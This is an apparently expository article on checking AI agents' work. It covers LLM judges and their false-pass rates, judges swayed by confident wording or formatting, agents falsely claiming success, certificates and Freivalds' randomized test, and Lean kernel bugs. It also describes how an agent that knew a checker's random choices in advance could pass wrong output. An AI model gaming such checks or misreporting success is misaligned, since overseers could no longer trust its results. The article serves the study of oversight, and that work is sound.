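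The reason two checkers fail on the same input matters for explaining the errors, but less for deciding whether to rely on their agreement. Suppose 20% of cases are hard, and each checker gets half of the hard cases wrong and all the others right. Each then errs 10% of the time overall. Even if their errors on the hard cases are independent, they err together in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of all cases, five times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall error rates. Knight and Leveson made a similar point in 1986, that the reason programs fail on the same input doesn't matter in operation.

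### A panel of accepted programs

In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (August 2026), Liang, Gan and colleagues asked two small models to write test inputs and expected outputs for programming-contest problems. They checked the results against programs that the contest sites had accepted as solutions. For each problem in one set of 114, they had three accepted programs. On inputs where all three gave the same output, one model's expected output matched it 28% of the time and the other's 50%. The researchers describe this as a measure of agreement with the three programs, not of truth, because accepted programs can share a defect.

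Using a panel of accepted programs instead of one reduced the measured benefit of a method that creates extra tests by altering a model's test inputs. When a single accepted program supplied the expected outputs, the method seemed to catch an extra 11.6 and 12.6 percentage points of the faulty programs. The gains fell to 2.1 and 2.2 points after the researchers removed every test on which the other two accepted programs failed or disagreed.

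Disagreement was also ambiguous. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 inputs that the panel had rejected, without seeing what the programs had done. From their judgments, the study estimates that 94% of all such inputs were invalid, meaning that the problem statement didn't permit them. Similarly, if a refund policy doesn't cover requests dated before the purchase, two correct programs may handle such a request differently. About 4% of the rejected inputs were valid, so the panel had wrongly discarded some good tests. Because the students reviewed only rejected inputs, the study can't estimate how often all three programs agreed on a wrong answer.

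### Making the second source more independent

Models that behave differently tend to share somewhat fewer errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks, beyond what chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted shared errors. The study didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a vote.

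A checker that uses a different method from the agent may share fewer of its errors than one that only uses a different model. To check the refund agent, a short script could take the purchase and return dates from the order system and apply the 14-day rule. A second language model reading the same customer's message might well apply a 30-day limit instead, because most shops offer 30 days. The script could contain a bug, but it wouldn't make an error for that reason.

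The evidence given to the checkers matters at least as much. If the first agent writes "returned on day 20, within the 30-day policy" and the shop passes only this summary to five other models, all five may approve the $120 refund because nothing they were given contradicts it. Their agreement then adds almost no evidence, however different the models are. A single checker with the order record and the policy page can find the error.

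Even the original record is a shared source, so an out-of-date policy page would mislead every checker that reads it. Knight and Leveson wrote that specifications must be "redundant and independent" for separate versions to avoid common design faults. They describe a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues in which developers wrote two specifications and compared them before writing any software. They contrast it with a project in which one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different language. The shop could compare its policy page with the terms in the customer's order confirmation, provided its software doesn't copy one from the other.

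## Language models as judges of agents' work

The shop could give the refund agent's report to a language model and ask whether the refund was right. Saying only that "a model checked it" leaves out what the model compared the refund with, which could be the policy, the page the agent cited, a list of criteria, or just what the model learned in training.

### What the judge compares the work with

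Each comparison can lead to a different verdict on the same $120.

| What the judge has | Likely verdict | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and the order record | Wrong, because $48 was due | A change of terms that the policy page doesn't show |
| The cited page and the agent's sentence about 30 days | Unsupported, because the page gives 14 days | The amount owed, which depends on the order |
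| A rubric: the customer received money, the report gives a reason, and it links to the policy | Right on all three points | Anything the rubric leaves out, such as the time limit |
| Only the agent's report | Probably right | That this shop doesn't use the common 30-day limit |

*Cited but Not Verified* scored citations using the method in the second row. In the third row, the judge can apply the rubric perfectly and still pass the refund, because nobody wrote down the relevant rule.

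An instruction such as "decide whether this refund is correct" doesn't move a judge out of the bottom row, because Mughal and Bilal only count something as a specification if it describes what the program should do. Of the 17 studies in their review that relied mainly on a model's own knowledge, seven dealt with visual or interactive systems such as phone apps and self-driving software. Mughal and Bilal suggest that testers of such systems often have no specification they can run. The shop has a written policy, so it can improve its judge by adding two documents to the prompt.

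### The case for model judges

A model judge can evaluate the meaning of an output. A schema accepts any text in the "reason" field, and an exact comparison rejects "United States" when the expected value is "American", but a model judge can detect that the two answers mean the same thing, or that an apology blames the customer.

Language models judge agents' work well when they are given the correct answer. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared web agents' answers with the correct ones, and its verdict matched a human's in 48 of 50 cases. Most of the 50 answers were wrong, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the judge recognises right ones. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports about 90% accuracy for a judge of repairs to an operating-system kernel. The judge's verdicts were checked against those of people who compared agents'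 repairs with the developers' own for 79 bugs.

Language models can also judge more work than human reviewers can. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes for METR. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three models each assessed about 8,750.

A shop that already had the right answer for every refund would have little need for a model to judge its agent's work. The more ambitious argument is that a model can judge work without having the right answer, because checking work is easier than producing it.

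### Is checking easier than producing?

The argument has three premises:

1. Confirming a right answer takes less work than finding one.
2. The judge has everything it needs to confirm the answer.
3. The judge actually does the confirming, and doesn't settle for an answer that looks right.

If all three hold, a model can reliably judge work that it couldn't reliably have done.

One argument for using language models as judges is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. This is true of a sudoku. To check a finished grid, the judge confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the printed clues are unchanged. The 27 checks are short, and there are no more of them for a puzzle that took longer to solve. The argument also holds for some sums. A bookkeeper may want to know which of 40 invoices make up a payment of $7,310. There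 are 2⁴⁰ possible selections, or about 1.1 trillion, but confirming a proposed one takes a single addition. In both cases a short script would check the answer more reliably than a language model, so the argument is strongest for tasks that don't need a model judge.

In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved whether a computer can also solve all of these problems quickly, which is the P versus NP question, so no theorem guarantees that finding a solution is harder than checking one.

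The refund example casts doubt on the first premise, because to check the refund the judge must read the policy, count the days and multiply by 0.4, just as the agent should have done. If the same model serves as agent and judge and tends to misread the limit, it can make that mistake in both roles.

Some claims take a judge at least as much work to check as they took the agent to make. If an agent conducting a literature review reports that no published trial contradicts its conclusion, nothing in the report can confirm this, so the judge has to search again at least as thoroughly. Finding one contradicting trial would refute the claim, but finding none would show only that two searches found nothing. Similarly, if an agent claims "I audited every file and found no other security problem," the judge can determine from the harness's log whether the agent opened every file, but has to repeat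 the audit to confirm that it overlooked nothing.

Claims about a whole run are hard to judge even when all the evidence is in the log. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three model judges with the majority verdict of three people on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The model judges agreed closely with people on narrow matters, such as whether an agent had used too many resources. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through long log files.

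### How often judges accept failed work

Li's main test used public results from 35 configurations of one coding agent on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each judge saw the issue and the agent's code change, and decided whether the change resolved the issue. Li compared the verdicts with the results of the benchmark's tests. A second test used 1,240 customer-service conversations from tau-bench, where the judge saw the company's policy and the whole conversation, including the results of tool calls. Li compared these verdicts with the final state of the database.

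*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with human verdicts on 106 runs of a web-browsing agent. Two of the judges, WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge, came from earlier work. The researchers built the third, the Universal Verifier.

| Work | Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
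| Code changes | GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| Code changes | GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Customer service | GPT-5 mini | 57% | 19% |
| Customer service | GPT-6 Sol | 7% | 79% |
| Web tasks | WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 60% | 12% |
| Web tasks | WebJudge (o4-mini) | 40% | 12% |
| Web tasks | Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 8% | 31% |

The figures for code are medians across the 35 configurations, and the rates for individual configurations varied widely. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one configuration's failed changes and 69% of another's.

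At these error rates, a model's approval is only weak evidence that a code change is correct. If half of all code changes are wrong, 43% of the changes GPT-5 mini accepts are wrong, as are 34% of those GPT-6 Sol accepts.

Some of the judges' apparent errors are actually errors in the tests, which can reject correct code and accept incorrect code. Li used another model, GPT-5.5, to review a sample of the changes, giving it the developers' own fix and tests. Its verdict differed from the test result for 23% of the changes that failed the tests but were accepted by most judges, and for 49% of those that passed but were rejected by most judges. Adjusting for this lowered the average rate of false passes by only two to four percentage points, but no engineer has checked GPT-5.5's verdicts.

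In customer service, GPT-6 Sol's 79% partly reflects a difference between what it and the database check were assessing. The policy prohibited agents from calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o did so much less often. The database check ignores the rule, but GPT-6 Sol was asked whether the agent had followed the policy. Nearly a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations mentioned the rule. These rejections may be correct about whether the agent followed the policy, even though they are false alarms about whether the database is in the right state.

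On retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude according to the database, but nearly 18 points higher according to GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. A company that used those verdicts to choose between the two agents would have picked the one that completed fewer tasks.

### Where work is hard, judging may be hard too

In Li's coding data, judges were 38–48 percentage points more likely to accept a failed change when no other configuration had solved the issue than when all of them had. This suggests that checking a change is not much easier than producing one, because if it were, judges should cope well with tasks that defeat most agents. Part of the gap may come from unfair tests, which OpenAI's audit found in many of the hardest tasks, so some of the accepted "failures" could be correct.

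Web tasks showed the opposite pattern in an older collection of 1,106 runs that Li reanalysed. Judges accepted failed runs more often on tasks that other agents had completed, perhaps because those runs came close to success. Together, the two results don't establish a general rule about which tasks are hard to judge.

A second, more consistent pattern was that judges were more lenient towards failures by stronger agents. On the same issues, they accepted failed changes from the more successful half of the 35 configurations 21–26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. The same trend appeared in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands. In the web runs, all 15 automatic evaluators were more lenient than average towards failures by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and stricter towards failures by the weakest, Llama 3.3. A plausible explanation is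 that a capable agent's mistakes look more like correct work. A judge that does well when tested on one agent may do worse on a newer one.

### Screenshots, rubrics and other evidence

The Universal Verifier's lower rate of false passes comes partly from how it handles evidence. WebVoyager's judge receives up to 30 screenshots at once, along with the agent's final answer, and can miss a decisive detail, such as a warranty the agent added to the basket. The Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It scores the criteria with and without the screenshots, so that a claim the images don't support shows up as a discrepancy. A separate step checks for purchases or other side effects that nobody requested.

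The criteria must be written before the judge sees the agent's run. Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote its rubric and scored the run in one step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. Models also invented requirements and penalised agents for not meeting them.

The researchers credit the verifier's design more than its underlying model, but both seem to matter in their results. When they upgraded WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 without changing its design, false passes on the 106 runs fell from 60% to 28%, and false alarms rose from 12% to 18%. The Universal Verifier, also running on GPT-5.2, cut false passes to 8% but rejected 31% of successes. On another 140 runs it accepted only 1% of failures, but the researchers had used those runs to refine it.

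Human annotators also miss failures. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures the annotators had overlooked, though persuasive reasoning could also have led some annotators to change correct verdicts.

Showing a judge more screenshots doesn't always make it more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 runs by phone-operating agents, which graduate students had labelled. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and a simple judge given 48 evenly spaced screenshots from each run did as well as most elaborate ones. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 16 fairly sharp screenshots gave 91.2% accuracy, while 192 blurry ones gave 86.6% at about the same cost.

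Wang and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong, and found that the main type of error depended on the model used as the judge. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 runs were wrongly marked as failures, often because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of 78 were wrongly marked as successes, often because the judge overlooked a condition in the task, such as finding the *nearest* car park, or accepted a job that was only partly done.

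Even with a good rubric, a judge can accept invalid work. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge with a carefully prepared rubric recognised 93% of valid code changes, but about a third of the changes it accepted (22 of roughly 63) were invalid. In ten of its 25 mistakes overall, it had missed or misapplied a requirement in the rubric. Human raters had disagreed with each other about 14 of the 22 invalid changes it accepted, so some of the errors come from unclear cases.

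The payment ledger and the policy page are the most direct evidence for the refund. A judge that can query both doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. If the shop only needs to check the amount, a script with the same access would be cheaper and would give the same answer every time. A judge is worth using when the shop also wants to know whether the agent's explanation to the customer was accurate.

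### Confident endings, formatting and repeated verdicts

The third premise, that the judge checks the work, fails if the judge responds to how the work sounds. Advani concludes that this happens with agents that claim success after failing. The judges seemed to respond to confident closing language in customer-service runs and to the amount of activity in AppWorld. Simple text classifiers, given the same number of human reviews, found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best judge.

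An experiment on code found no such effect. For 2,100 combinations of agent and issue, Li showed the judges the code change alone, the change with the agent's own final message, or the change with that agent's message about a different issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failed code that judges accepted by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is consistent with no effect. Li's design is stronger because it controlled what the judges saw, but it covers only one setting. A judge of code always has the code to read. Confident language could matter more when the judge has less to check, such as a conversation that reveals little about the true state of a database.

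Formatting can also sway a verdict. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, asked three models which of two answers was more faithful to a text. The answers were identical, except that one began with a bullet point. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose the bulleted version. GLM-5.2 chose it about 90% of the time when the answer was one or two words long and 65% of the time when it had at least 16 words. DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly chose the plain version when answers were short, but chose the bulleted version 81% of the time when they were long. The order of the two versions never changed, so a preference for the first or second position may explain some of these results.

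Judges can also give different verdicts on the same work. When Li submitted the same code changes a second time, the three judges repeated their original verdicts in 88–92% of cases.

### Do judges prefer their own family's work?

Researchers have long suspected that models favour text they wrote themselves, but the evidence from agents' work is mixed. In the web runs, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. The 15 evaluators were also 5.0 points more lenient towards Claude on average, so most of that gap may not be favouritism. A Qwen judge recognised Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often than other agents' successes, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often than other agents' failures. The other 11 comparisons showed no clear difference.

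In customer service, when two OpenAI models judged OpenAI's own GPT-4o, GPT-6 Sol favoured it and GPT-5 mini disfavoured it. If one company's models serve as both agent and judge, the greater risk is probably that they make the same mistakes, rather than that the judge favours its own company's models.

### Faulty wrong answers in tests of judges

To measure a judge's bias, researchers need wrong answers for the judge to reject, and they often have a model write them. Ballı describes a test set, built in July 2026, in which this went wrong. Each item paired a right answer about a Turkish text with a wrong one, and GLM-5.2 picked the right answer in only 64% of 500 items, compared with 96% in English.

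The evidence seemed to confirm that GLM was weak in Turkish. The gap appeared in a first sample of 50 items and persisted in the larger one, and GLM's technical reports suggested that its training data contained little Turkish. When Gemini rather than DeepSeek wrote the wrong answers, GLM's score rose to 100%, which made the problem look like a peculiar interaction between GLM and DeepSeek.

Then Ballı read some of the items and found that a setting meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also cut off DeepSeek's answers after five tokens (word fragments). Of the supposed wrong answers, 81% were the beginning of a polite phrase such as "Of course", and 12% were copies of the right answer. After Ballı corrected the setting, GLM scored 100% and the effect disappeared.

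Ballı argues that such faults are hard to detect mechanically when a model writes the wrong answers, because no rule connects a wrong answer to the right one. If a script creates the wrong answer, for example by changing a number, a second script can confirm the change. In a trial with 50 sentences, the first script silently skipped 20 changes, and a comparison of the texts caught all 20.

The contrast is slightly overstated. The same comparison would have found the copied answers in the Turkish set, and a word count would have found the rest, since DeepSeek's answers averaged two words and Gemini's averaged 47. A fluent "wrong" answer that happens to be right is a harder problem, because neither check would detect it.

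Ballı's remedy is to read 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance that *n* random items include at least one faulty item is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 30% faulty, 13 items are enough for a 99% chance. With 10% faulty, it takes 44.

### Whether explanations help the person checking

Agents usually explain their answers, but the experiment in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives no sign that explanations help people spot errors. It used 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition-level maths problems. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show that explanations hurt.

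Three small models gained much more from the explanation. When they answered immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time without it and 84.8% with it. But when they could reason first, they reached 85.0% without it. The explanation seems to have replaced reasoning that a capable checker could do alone.

To study this on a larger scale, Zhu and colleagues sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a model had judged it correctly without the explanation. Their score is the judge's average accuracy across the four groups after it sees the explanation. A judge that accepts everything scores 0.5, even if most answers are right.

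Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have among the lowest scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. The questions that strong models still get wrong are also harder, which may explain part of this. Training can make wrong answers harder to catch too. For one model, Tulu 3.1, explanations exposed 72% of the wrong grade-school maths answers that judges had otherwise accepted, but 60% after further training on people's preferences.

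Rewriting the explanations in numbered steps or simpler language gave no consistent improvement, and neither did making the least confident ones sound uncertain. Adding new information helped. In maths, it was enough to compare the answer with other attempts by the same model and point out where they differed. That didn't work reliably for factual questions, because each claim needed checking against something outside the explanation. Scores rose when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the individual claims and marked the doubtful ones.

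The refund agent's explanation, "full refund under the 30-day policy", is a factual claim of this kind. It is short, clear and consistent with the payment. Rewording it would not reveal the error, but a note beside it that the policy page gives 14 days would.

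## Certificates and formal proofs

A certificate is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm a result. For example, if an agent reports that 8051 is not prime and adds that 8051 = 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the claim with one multiplication, without knowing how the agent found the factors or how often it makes mistakes. Wrong factors would fail this check even if the agent's explanation were persuasive enough to convince a model judge.

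### Results that carry their own confirmation

Certificates can also settle less obvious questions. An agent might have to fit a conference's workshops into two time slots so that nobody has to attend two at once. The workshops can be drawn as a graph, in which each workshop is a point and a line joins two points if anyone has signed up for both. Such a timetable exists exactly when the graph is two-colourable, meaning that every point can be coloured red or blue without a line joining two points of the same colour.

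If the agent finds a timetable, the timetable is its own certificate, and the checker only has to look at each line once. A report that no timetable exists is harder to confirm, since the agent may have searched badly. But the agent can prove it by giving an odd cycle, which is a loop with an odd number of points. Suppose workshop A shares a participant with B, B with C, C with D, D with E, and E with A. Colours must alternate around the loop, so if A is red, B is blue, C is red, D is blue and E is red. But a line joins E to A, so no colouring works. The checker only has to confirm those five lines, even if the conference has a thousand workshops.

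In *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues describe programs designed to work this way. For an input *x*, such a program returns an output *y* and a certificate *w*. A checker tests a condition *W*, and the designer proves that

*W*(*x*, *y*, *w*) ⇒ *y* is a correct output for *x*.

This has the same form as Barr and colleagues' definition of soundness, D(a) ⇒ G(a), but here a theorem establishes the implication for every input. A second theorem, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, guarantees that a correct program can always supply a certificate. A program could still give the right answer with a garbled certificate, which would make the checker raise a false alarm.

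Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a related idea, program checking, in the late 1980s. Their checker needs no certificate, but it can run the program again on inputs it selects. It must almost always accept the program's answer if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject an answer that is wrong.

Suppose a program compares two graphs and reports that they differ, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. To test this answer, a checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first graph. If the graphs really differ, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same, the program cannot determine which graph was shuffled, so it has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. A consistent misreading can satisfy a metamorphic relation every time,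 but a theorem limits how often any wrong answer of "different" can pass this check.

### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds devised an even simpler random check in the 1970s. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices (square grids of numbers), *A* and *B*, and returns *C*. For grids with *n* rows and columns, the textbook method takes *n*³ multiplications, and repeating it would cost as much as the original work. Freivalds' test avoids this:

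1. Choose a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept *C* if the two results are equal.

Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 instead of 50. The test has four possible choices of *r*.

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
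|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

Half of the choices expose this error, and at least half expose the error in any wrong product, whatever its size. Let *E* = *AB* − *C*. The test accepts when every entry of *Er* is zero. If *C* is wrong, *E* has a nonzero entry *e*, say in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Er* is then *e* × *r*ⱼ + *s*, where *s* does not depend on *r*ⱼ. The totals for *r*ⱼ = 0 and *r*ⱼ = 1 differ by *e*, so at most one of them can be zero. A wrong product therefore passes a round with probability at most ½.

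Twenty rounds with fresh random columns reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For *n* = 1,000, the twenty rounds take up to 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the textbook method. In exact arithmetic the test never rejects a correct product, but with rounded decimals the tester has to allow a small difference.

Twenty verdicts from a model judge offer no such guarantee. In Freivalds' test, the randomness comes from the checker's own coin tosses, so the bound holds whatever caused the error. But the agent must not know the tosses in advance. If it knew that *r* would be (1, 0), it could put any values in the second column of *C* without being caught.

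### What a proof assistant checks

Most claims have no purpose-built test like this one, but a formal proof can serve as a certificate for any mathematical statement that someone manages to prove. People or models write the proof in a language with exact rules for every step, and a program called a proof assistant checks it. In 2026, many AI-written proofs use the proof assistant Lean.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small component called the kernel, which must check every proof. Each statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. The kernel checks that the object has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a variable for whole numbers doesn't contain text. The proof can come from a source as unreliable as a language model, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

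Here is a refund function in Lean, with a theorem about it. Prices are in cents.

```lean
def refund (price days : Nat) : Nat :=
  if days ≤ 30 then price else 2 * price / 5

theorem refund_le_price (price days : Nat) :
    refund price days ≤ price := by
  unfold refund
  split <;> omega
```

The theorem is that a refund never exceeds the price. It covers every price and every number of days, whereas a test suite is only a partial specification. But it doesn't rule out the function's wrong 30-day limit, because it is true of both this function and the correct one.

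Anyone who relies on a formal proof has to trust the kernel, the axioms (statements accepted without proof), the definitions, and the match between the formal statement and the claim in words.

### When the kernel has a bug

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the invalid proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to a programming mistake in the kernel, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

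The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel that users run as a second check. That version had a different bug, which its developers had already fixed. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) cites the episode as evidence against rechecking, and its author knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A search with a specialised AI had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These cases show that a second kernel can catch errors the first misses, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so in ordinary proofs, because the bugs came from a deliberate search.

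Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that whatever it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner produced con-ron, a version in another programming language, to reduce that risk. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so con-leche isn't fully independent of the official kernel.

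No checker can remove the need to trust some axioms. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is free of contradiction if and only if standard set theory is still free of contradiction when one also assumes that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. A more practical danger is that a proof can add its own axioms and assume what it should prove. This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses.

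### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line, AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

Nobody could read 17 million lines in a day, but the statement is only a few lines long in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It covers every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero, except 1 and numbers of the form −2 × (*n* + 1), where *n* is a natural number. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula correctly gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

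Those lines depend on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which also had to be right. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have written it to suit the proof. Their project also used the same body of definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes, and a badly wrong definition would probably have interfered with that work.

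The table combines checks from *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| What one has to trust | What could have gone wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | A bug lets an invalid proof through | Ran Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers, which all accepted the proof |
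| Axioms | The proof assumes its own conclusion | Listed the axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones |
| Definitions | "Zeta function" means something else in the code | Relied on Mathlib's expert-vetted definitions and confirmed that its files were unaltered |
| Match with the claim | The code proves a different theorem | Wrote the statement in a separate file and used two programs to compare it with the theorem proved |

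Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The kernels then checked this export, which contains only inert data, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. Con-leche checked the 62-gigabyte file in three and a quarter minutes on a large computer. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron returned no verdict because they didn't support a feature that the proof used, and Sutherland recorded this as "declined" rather than as a rejection. The communities certified the proof as correct the next day.

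### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A research paper that comes with Lean code hasn't necessarily been checked this way. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

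About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The withdrawals are therefore no evidence that Lean accepted a bad proof, and only very weak evidence that the code prevented errors. All three resulted from the same mistake, and a manuscript chosen at random would have had about a 55% chance of having no code.

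Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the whole conjecture, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could think the paper had a machine-checked proof of it.

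### How often formal statements miss the meaning

Xena uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A Lean version stated for "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake like this mainly wastes effort, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. Mistakes are more dangerous when they produce a true statement that is easier to prove than the intended one.

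*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often models mistranslate statements into Lean. Models translated 227 statements from university textbooks, without proofs. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well formed and two model judges both considered it faithful. An agent that ran GPT-5.2 and could test its code in Lean produced well-formed translations of 198 statements (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) passed. Reviewers examined the 67 well-formed translations that failed and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the agent's well-formed translations were unfaithful to the original statements.

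In one example, the agent had to express that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. By convention, Mathlib assigns an inverse of 0 to matrices that have no inverse, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

Letting the agent see Lean's error messages nearly tripled the number of translations the judges accepted, but it also raised the share of well-formed translations they rejected from 17% to 37%. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, and the judges rejected nine. With the error messages, it produced 203, and they rejected 76. An agent that revises its code until Lean accepts it can end up with a statement that differs from the original.

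Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote well-formed translations of 94% and 96% of the statements without any tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but two stronger models reviewed the rejected ones and found real errors in only four. Four is a lower bound on the number of faulty translations, because nobody reviewed the ones the judge accepted. The textbooks are public, so the statements may have been in both models' training data.

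Harder material is still difficult to formalize faithfully. *FormalTCS* (2026) reports that, for a benchmark of research in theoretical computer science, experts had to revise 31% of the formal theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) used a model judge to compare textbook results with Lean versions from three systems, and found that 54%, 73% and 82% of the versions were faithful. Common faults were covering only part of a result and adding conditions that the textbook didn't have. One Lean version proved a result for *n* = 1 to 7 instead of for every *n*. A kernel will accept proofs of these weakened statements.

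Expert review is also difficult when a statement depends on many new definitions. Xena describes a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, mostly outside Mathlib, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the crucial ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is the proof itself, because if one described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false. This reasoning doesn't help when an error weakens a statement but leaves it true.

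### A right theorem with a wrong explanation

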